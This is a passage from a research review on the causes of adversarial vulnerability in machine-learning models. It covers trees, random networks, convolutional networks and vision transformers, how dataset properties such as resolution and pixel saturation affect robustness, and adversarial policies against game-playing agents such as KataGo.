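Standard trees are vulnerable even with eight inputs, and on HIGGS even with 10.5 million training examples, so vulnerability requires neither high dimension nor a shortage of data. However, some of the changes that fool the trees may also change the true label. Nobody can check by eye whether a patient whose measurements all shift by 6% of their range still belongs in the same group. Changes to the images are easier to judge, and Chen and colleagues describe those that fooled the standard trees as imperceptible noise.

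The search also overstates robustness. On a smaller task, telling 2s from 6s, an exact method found the smallest possible change for each digit. Those changes averaged 0.064, compared with 0.168 for the search.

To explain the failures, Chen and colleagues give an example with ten points in a plane. A horizontal split classifies eight correctly, but every point is close enough to the line for a small move to take it across, so accuracy under attack is zero. A vertical split classifies seven correctly, and no allowed move changes its answers. Ordinary training produces the horizontal split because it is more accurate. In the terms used by Ilyas and colleagues, the horizontal split uses a non-robust feature and the vertical split uses a robust one.

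The robust trees choose each split by its worst score after an attacker has moved the nearby points. On MNIST, this made the change needed to fool the trees five times as large without reducing accuracy, so the vulnerability came from the usual rule for choosing splits, not from the trees' form. On cod-rna, the robust rule lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and improved robustness only slightly, possibly because the useful information lies close to the thresholds.

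### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has random weights, so it cannot have learned non-robust features or memorised wrong labels. Its answers are arbitrary, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input that gets the opposite answer from the original input. If an untrained network has such examples, training data cannot be their only source.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear function with random weights w. When the dimension d is large, w is nearly perpendicular to any given input x, so the score w·x is small compared with ‖w‖‖x‖. A step of about ‖x‖/√d against the weights is typically enough to reverse the score's sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and the step is 1.8% of the input's length. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the step has an ℓ2 length of 0.5, which is a common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

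*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves a similar result for fully connected networks of fixed depth. It assumes that the weights are independent and normally distributed, that each layer is much narrower than the one before, and that the units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed input x, moving along the gradient by ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension d grows. The proof works because the output at x is small while the gradient stays above a minimum length everywhere nearby.

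Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, unlike the sphere argument of Gilmer and colleagues. The networks they study are vulnerable even on tasks where some other classifier has no adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham consider these tasks the interesting ones because people can solve them.

Later proofs relaxed the conditions. Bubeck et al. (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step finds an adversarial example in random two-layer networks unless they are exponentially wide. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, showed that adversarial examples also exist in random networks of any fixed depth, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. They attribute these examples to the networks being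 nearly linear around a typical input, where the gradient barely changes.

The conditions of that proof are extreme if taken literally. For a network with one hidden layer, the narrowest layer must be wider than the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest. With 3,072 inputs, that is more than 10^200 units, even if the unspecified constant is only 1. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width, which suggests that the earlier limits came from the method of proof. Their result also requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

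Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows as a power of the number of inputs, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples. So random weights do not guarantee vulnerability, although such a function is useless as a classifier.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, extended this line of work to convolutional networks with an argument that does not use linearity. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose that half of all rotations of x give a positive output and half a negative one, as happens when every unit's response to −x is the opposite of its response to x. In high dimensions, any set that contains half of the rotations comes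 close to nearly all the others, so x almost certainly has a slightly rotated copy with the opposite output. This argument also relies on concentration of measure, but over rotations of a single input instead of over the data.

The relevant dimension in Daniely's theorem is the number of values at each position of the input. A colour image has three per pixel, far too few for the theorem to guarantee a small perturbation. If the first layer reads separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each position has 768 values, which makes the guarantee more useful. The theorem guarantees that a perturbation exists but gives no method for finding it.

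These results show that learning from data is not necessary for this kind of sensitivity. Data may still play a part in trained networks, because training changes the weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, 2022) also notes that what holds for random networks may not hold for trained ones. It shows separately that gradient training of two-layer ReLU networks favours non-robust networks even when robust ones that fit the same data exist. According to Montanari and Wu, that result covers training sets of up to about √d examples, where d is the number of input values, or about 55 images with 3,072 values each.

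In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones on MNIST. They scaled every image to an ℓ2 length of 28, which makes ‖x‖/√d equal to 1, and attacked 1,000 images. For most of these, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of a few units changed the network's answer. These distances are similar in scale to those in random networks, but that does not establish that the cause is the same.

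### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network starts by applying small filters to neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them at every layer. In 2021 several groups reported that transformers withstood attacks better. Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons used models that differed in size and training method. When they trained convolutional networks with the transformers' training methods, the convolutional networks withstood attacks equally well, so the transformers' apparent advantage came largely from their training.

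Two designs can be equally robust and still have different weaknesses. Mahmood and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* that attacks do not readily transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. Either the designs learn different fragile patterns from the same photographs, or each has faults of its own. They also built an attack that combines the gradients of both, and it defeated a defence that used the two designs together. Some perturbations therefore work on both designs, but ordinary attacks on one design miss them.

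The random-network theorems cannot settle which explanation is right. Daniely's argument fits patch-reading layers like those at the start of a transformer, but the theorem does not cover attention. The retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues used convolutional networks. It would help to run the shifted-label experiment in both directions between transformers and convolutional networks. If a new transformer learned to classify ordinary photographs from a transformer's perturbations but a convolutional network learned little from them, the two designs would be relying on different patterns in the data.

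### Which causes appear where

The table shows where the evidence supports each cause. "Ruled out" means that the model lacks the property in question.

| Cause | Linear models | Nearest neighbours | Trees | Untrained networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear response | Present but not sufficient | Ruled out | Ruled out | Supported at fixed depth | Supported for some attacks |
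| Reversible patterns in the data | Supported | Not shown | Supported | Ruled out | Supported |
| Fitting noise or wrong labels | Supported | Supported | Not tested | Ruled out | Supported |
| Bias of gradient training | Not needed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Proved only for small fully connected networks |

No single cause explains the vulnerability of every type of model. Linearity cannot explain why trees or nearest neighbours fail, and nothing learned from data can explain why random networks do. Evidence supports more causes for convolutional networks than for any other type, which may be why researchers who studied only them found evidence for so many explanations.

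The best candidate for a shared cause among trained models is that ordinary training rewards correct answers but ignores how far each example is from an input the model would get wrong. A weight penalty on raw pixels, the removal of conflicting neighbours, worst-case splits and adversarial training all take that distance into account. Each made its own kind of model more robust, so ignoring the distance counts as a cause in all four kinds.

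This account does not explain why the most accurate model should lie so close to the data. In the trees, the reason was a fragile split that happened to be the most accurate, and in nearest neighbours it was conflicting labels. There is no such reason in artificial cases like the black and white half-images, where ordinary training produced a robust model. The account also doesn't fit untrained networks, since they have no training objective to correct.

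## How much of the vulnerability comes from the dataset?

Adversarial training works far better on some datasets than on others. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares MNIST with CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary classifiers differ by less than 3 points in accuracy. After PGD training, a network classifies 89.3% of MNIST digits correctly when the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.3, but only 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget about a tenth as large. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues got 37.3% at best, at half the CIFAR-10 budget.

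The three data sets differ in pixel values, image size, variety and the distance between classes, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. Several groups have tried to separate the effects of these properties.

### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding and colleagues first show mathematically that if a transformation rearranges the inputs without merging any two of them, the best possible ordinary accuracy stays the same, because a classifier can undo the transformation. But robust accuracy can change, because the transformation alters the distances between inputs.

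Two tasks with the same inputs can both allow perfect ordinary accuracy but differ greatly in adversarial vulnerability. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the label depends on whether the first number exceeds 1/2, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can flip the label of only a share 2ε of the inputs, or 6% at ε = 8/255. If the label depends on whether the average exceeds 1/2, the attacker can shift every number and flip the label of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of the inputs. For d = 3,072 and the same budget, that is at least about 92%.

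They then altered real images without changing what the images show. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each pixel value x towards black or white:

new value = 1/2 + 1/2 · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Setting p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, and an infinite p makes every pixel value 0 or 1. At p = 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. New networks were trained and attacked on each version of the images.

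Up to p = 16, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks hardly changed. The robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. At p = 1, which makes images greyer, robust accuracy was 33.0%. Blurring the edges of MNIST digits also lowered robust accuracy but had little effect on accuracy on unattacked images. Even changing the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera setting might, affected the results of PGD training.

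MNIST's good results are therefore due in large part to its nearly black-and-white pixels. Ding and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and on a version of it that keeps only the outlines.

| Data | Ordinary training, accuracy | PGD training, accuracy | PGD training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

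Networks classify the outlines less accurately but much more robustly. One likely reason is that a network can round pixels that are all 0 or 1, which erases any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network had learned a similar trick, which did not help against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attackers, who can change a few pixels a lot. Saturated photographs are an intermediate case. At p = 16, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91, so an attacker has to lower it by 0.41 instead of 0.1 to make it darker than mid-grey. Saturation therefore keeps the patterns that predict the label but changes which of them an attacker with a fixed budget can reverse.

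Ding and colleagues also tested whether saturated images give the attacker less room, since a pixel value of 1 can only be lowered. They let attacks leave the valid range, but this did not produce the difference expected under that explanation.

All the robust accuracies here come from adversarially trained networks. They show that the data strongly affect how much robustness adversarial training can achieve, but they don't explain why ordinary training achieves almost none.

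### More pixels

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace the effect of image size to the networks. For a small ℓ∞ budget, an attack raises the loss by about

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all d input values. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this sum to grow in proportion to d. But engineers set a network's starting weights smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. Typical gradients then shrink like 1/√d and the sum grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for untrained fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

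To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on image size, but the gradient sum still grew like √d, and vulnerability rose with it.

The data cannot have caused that rise. A network could average each block of copied pixels to recover the small image, and an ℓ∞ attacker can't move an average by more than ε. Any robust accuracy possible at 32 pixels is therefore also possible at 256. With strong enough PGD training, networks at all four sizes reached the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, which did not become more vulnerable on enlarged digits, also fits this account.

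Copying pixels to enlarge an image adds no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested real high-resolution photographs, which do contain more detail. They took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, at 256 pixels a side, and shrank them. Vulnerability again rose with image size. This time, PGD-trained networks did better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so they could use the extra detail.

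### How many ways the images vary

Images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels. A data set's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe its images. On a k-dimensional set, the number of neighbours within a radius r of a point grows like r^k, so the distances to the nearest few neighbours give an estimate of k. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this method in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* and estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 values.

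Such low dimensions weaken the concentration argument. For a model with 1% error in the sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues, the upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error is 0.04 times the radius in 3,072 dimensions but 0.46 times the radius in 26. Images do not lie on a sphere, so this example only illustrates how much the limit depends on the dimension used.

Intrinsic dimension also affects how much training data a network needs. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds and controlled how many of the image generator's inputs could vary. When more inputs varied, networks needed more training examples to reach a given test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference to the number of examples needed, whereas more pixels made the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues easier to attack.

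Pope and colleagues did not attack any networks, so their experiments don't show that a higher intrinsic dimension causes vulnerability. The estimates are also rough. Estimates from other methods range from 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10, and for images generated from 128 free inputs, their own method gave 20 to 32.

### Distance between classes

If an image of a cat and an image of a dog were less than twice the attack budget apart, an attacker could turn either one into the same image, and no classifier could label that image correctly in both cases. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels.

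| ℓ∞ distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest training pair | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Closest test and training pair | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
| Attack budget | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the budget.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An attack of size r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. They conclude that training methods are at fault, because they either fail to keep the network's output smooth around the data or do much worse on test images than on training images.

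The proof assumes a classifier that knows every possible member of each class, while a real one has only examples. ℓ∞ separation is also easy to satisfy, because two photographs count as well separated if a single value differs by 0.212, even when all the others match. An image's label can also change within the gap between classes, since people relabelled some MNIST digits after changes of 0.3.

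Separated classes can also be hard to learn robustly. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that for some well-separated classes, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the number of input values d, but the robust error of a linear classifier trained on n examples can still be of order d/n. For any data set size, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn one that is both accurate and robust from that much data. These are worst cases, and they don't show that photographs are this hard to learn robustly.

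Distance between classes does not determine robustness by itself. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of black-and-white MNIST digits until the classes were, on average, as close together as in a blurred version. PGD-trained networks scored 98.6% for resilience to attack on these digits and 91.3% on the blurred ones.

Still, closeness may matter where small details decide the label. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, define label sharpness as the largest value of

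|yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

over pairs from 1,000 images with labels 0 and 1. It is the reciprocal of the distance between the closest two images with different labels. It was about 2.5 times as high for radiology images as for natural ones, as one might expect when a small tumour changes the label of a scan. Across 11 data sets and six network designs, networks trained on sharper data were less robust, and the medical ones were substantially more vulnerable. This is a correlation, and radiology images differ from photographs in many other respects.

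### The same photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of image size in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank large images from three datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which changed the resolution but not the subject. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 computer-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

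They trained 16 networks for each data set and resolution, 192 in all. Each set of 16 combined four designs with four treatments: no defence, JPEG compression of the input, denoising, and adversarial training. Their version of PGD had no effective limit on the size of the change and stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image, so it estimates the smallest successful change to each image. They measured changes by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value. The table gives the MSE at which attacks succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images, for the most robust network at each resolution.

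| Data | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ |

On VegSeed, the typical change per value fell from 6.6 brightness steps to 1.7, a 15-fold fall in MSE. Part of that fall comes from a change of network, because the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the MSE fell by a factor of 5.6, the same factor as on Food-30.

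As image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, attacks needed a smaller change per pixel but a larger total change. The wider images have 39 times as many values. The ℓ2 length of the change in the table rose from about 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed and from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30. If extra pixels made no difference, as with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the MSE would have stayed level. If vulnerability grew like √d, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predict, it would have fallen 39-fold. The observed falls were between 6-fold and 23-fold.

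The number of inputs to the network cannot be the whole explanation. One of the four designs uses CLIP, an image model trained on pictures with captions, and first resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network always receives the same number of inputs. Without any defence, its MSE still fell 10-fold on VegSeed and 26-fold on ResynthDB. The detail in the pictures and the number of values the attacker controlled did change for this design.

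Making the network give a particular wrong answer took a change to the image not much larger than making it give any wrong answer. On VegSeed, the targeted attack needed 3.8 times the MSE of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400, where the change was therefore 1.5 times as long. The ratio also fell on Food-30, but on ResynthDB it fell and then rose again. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed vanishes as the dimension grows if each class is spread widely enough over the space of images and the network assigns each answer at least a fixed share of that space.

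### Why the theorems do not explain the trend

Real images break the first of those conditions, which earlier theorems also need. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem says that, for a change with mean squared error γ, an image with n values is misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

Here U is the maximum density of the class, and U = 1 would mean the class is spread evenly over all possible images. If U stays bounded, the probability approaches 1 as n grows. But if the class occupies a tiny region, U is very large and the bound is useless.

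Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around each class, aligned with the class's main directions of variation, and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the classes' share of the space shrinks rapidly as resolution increases. The theorem is then uninformative unless γ exceeds λ/π. At 32 pixels this threshold is about 0.25, enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, while the attacks in the table needed less than a hundredth of that. The volumes are approximate because the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by altering a few hundred originals, for example by rotating or cropping them.

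Attacks can still get easier with resolution when the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem gives conditions that make adversarial examples unavoidable, but networks can also have avoidable ones. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to a small region in this way, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Training may still fail to find that classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks. The results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where the data could not be the cause, suggest that the networks account for at least part of the trend.

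### Measuring concentration directly

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limit from data instead of assuming a distribution. A model with error rate α gets some set E of inputs wrong, and an attacker succeeds on every input within ε of E. The lowest possible robust error is therefore

min over all sets E with Pr(E) ≥ α of Pr(distance from x to E ≤ ε)

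Nobody can search every set, so for ℓ∞ attacks they search only sets made of everything outside a collection of boxes. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of images and boxes grow together. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) instead uses sets on one side of a flat boundary.

The limit can be low. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 in some direction, and a model misclassifies only the 5% of the data at one extreme of that direction. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 raises its error to only about 6.1%. Concentration forces a large robust error only if the data vary little in every direction relative to the size of the attack.

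On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found that in most settings the best robust models had far more error under attack than concentration requires, and concluded that concentration is not the only reason for the vulnerability. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that used optimal transport instead and put the lowest possible error under attack on standard data sets at zero for typical budgets. But the best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues had an error of 26.3% under attack, or 20.5% when images that the attack had made invalid were excluded.

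The true gap may be smaller, because these limits show that a set of errors with few close neighbours exists, but Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that learning a classifier with those errors might be much harder or even infeasible. The measurements also used small images, so they don't show how concentration changes with resolution.

### What carries over from small images

Some conclusions from small images do hold for larger ones. In the 2026 study, ordinary networks failed under tiny changes at every resolution, and adversarial training gave the most robust network in 11 of 12 combinations of data set and size. The shifted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also worked on ImageNet, so non-robust features are not unique to CIFAR-10.

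Robustness levels transfer poorly between datasets. MNIST results at large ℓ∞ budgets depend on its nearly black-and-white pixels, and a CIFAR-10 budget is not equivalent on larger photographs, where attacks need a smaller change per pixel. The 2026 study also found that robustness was lowest, and fell most steeply as resolution increased, on ResynthDB, where the classes differ only by faint traces left by image generators.

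The budget at which attacks switch from model-specific faults to patterns in the data may also depend on image size. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary attacks stopped relying on model-specific faults somewhere between 3/255 and 8/255. If both kinds of attack need smaller changes per pixel on larger photographs, the switch should come at a smaller budget, and an attack of 4/255 on ImageNet could consist almost entirely of changes to patterns in the data.

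## Do exploits of game-playing agents share a cause with image perturbations?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from rewards for its actions rather than from labelled examples. Training adjusts a neural network, called its policy, that turns what the agent observes into an action. An attacker can make the agent fail by altering the observation before it reaches the network, much as one would alter a photograph, or by joining the game as an opponent and using legal moves to lead the agent into situations it handles badly. Researchers call a strategy trained to beat one particular agent an adversarial policy.

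### Changing what the agent observes

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues used three learning algorithms to train agents to play four Atari games. Each agent's input was the last four screens in greyscale, 28,224 values scaled between 0 and 1. The researchers treated the agent's preferred action as the correct label and moved the input one gradient step away from it, using the attack Goodfellow and colleagues had derived from local linearity. In many cases, changing each value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, cut the agent's score by half or more.

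An attacker who could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels did even more damage. The total was enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. In Pong, such an attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. The ball's position normally predicts where the agent should move, so this perturbation inserted a predictive pattern, as one would expect from the non-robust features explanation.

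Attacks also transferred between agents trained from different random weights and, less strongly, between agents trained with different algorithms. Each agent generates its own training data by playing, so these agents had learned the same game from different screen images. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) describes such policies as vulnerable in much the same way as image classifiers. At any single step, a policy of this kind is an image classifier whose classes are actions, so there is little reason to look for a separate cause for these attacks.

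### An opponent that wins by lying down

Attackers can rarely edit another agent's input directly. A pedestrian can't change the pixels in a car's camera but can step into the road. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore let the attacker control only the body of the victim's opponent. They used simulated robots that compete in pairs, such as a runner trying to cross a line and a blocker trying to stop it. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Once the victim's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the adversary's environment, so learning to beat it is an ordinary one-player problem. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps.

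In the blocking game, the adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions while the runner fell over without being touched. To check whether the adversary worked through what the runner observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This blindfolded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but a normal blocker now won 78% of games against it.

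Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain these wins. Opponents that moved at random or not at all each won less than 1% of games in blocking and sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. The adversary had found body positions that the runner handled unusually badly, much as an attack on a photograph finds a change that does far more damage than random noise of the same size.

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the number of input dimensions affects vulnerability. In sumo wrestling, adversaries did much better in matches between humanoids, where 24 numbers describe the opponent's joints, than in matches between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers do. But a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dimension.

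When the runner trained further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first had, but by tripping the runner from the ground. The extra training may therefore have removed most of the original weakness and left an ordinary physical weakness. A runner trained against both normal and adversarial blockers also lost 57% of its games to the normal blocker, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner had relied on features that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain attacks on images.

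### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The robots were mediocre at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins.

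KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level above 128 visits.

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it did not need access to the network's weights.

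The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game by passing too. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated a lead of 134 points on average, but under the scoring rules it was 86 points behind. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but the trick depended on a computer scoring rule that counts stones most players would treat as dead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which found the cyclic attack.

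In a typical game, the adversary first builds a small group that looks dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. Over the next hundred or more moves, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing some of the stones around or inside it, but it plays elsewhere. In the game that Wang and colleagues analyse most closely, KataGo could have saved its ring until the adversary's move 189. KataGo's network usually predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

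| KataGo's search per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary is a poor player. A version that Wang and colleagues put on a public server earned a novice's rank over more than 2,300 games. The adversary therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo's play.

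Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. The strategy worked much better when a human used it. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the research team won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on the same server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

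### Three defences, each attacked anew

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more than a year of such training, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the second, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. The transformer reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

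| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
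| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last compute figure is high because it includes the original adversary's training and because the transformer's training was short. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

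The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the nine-round network lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, so robustness training had weakened its ordinary play.

The cyclic variants differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against every variant in the same way. The hardened networks learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

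Wu had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer's failure makes that explanation less likely, and Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. In self-play, an agent's opponent shares its weaknesses, so the agent rarely meets positions that would expose them.

### Two meaningless stones

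Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, studied an attack that has features of both image perturbations and hostile opponents. They took positions from real Go games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as a stone deep inside territory that already belongs to one player. To check that a stone made no difference, they required KataGo's estimate of the win probability, using 800 simulations (a measure of search similar to visits), to stay nearly the same. The added stones are a perturbation with a small ℓ0 size, and the win-probability check replaces the assumption in image attacks that the true label stays the same.

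An attack on a game succeeded if the researchers found any position where the extra stones led the program to choose a move that cut its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points, for example from 90% to 40%. On 19 games AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, two extra stones were enough in every game when KataGo used no search and in 68% of games when it used 50 simulations. One extra stone was enough in 84% and 21% of games, respectively. These rates overstate how often a given position is vulnerable, because there were hundreds of thousands of altered positions to try in each game.

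Three amateur players checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised all the losing moves a network made without search as mistakes, but only 70% of those made with search.

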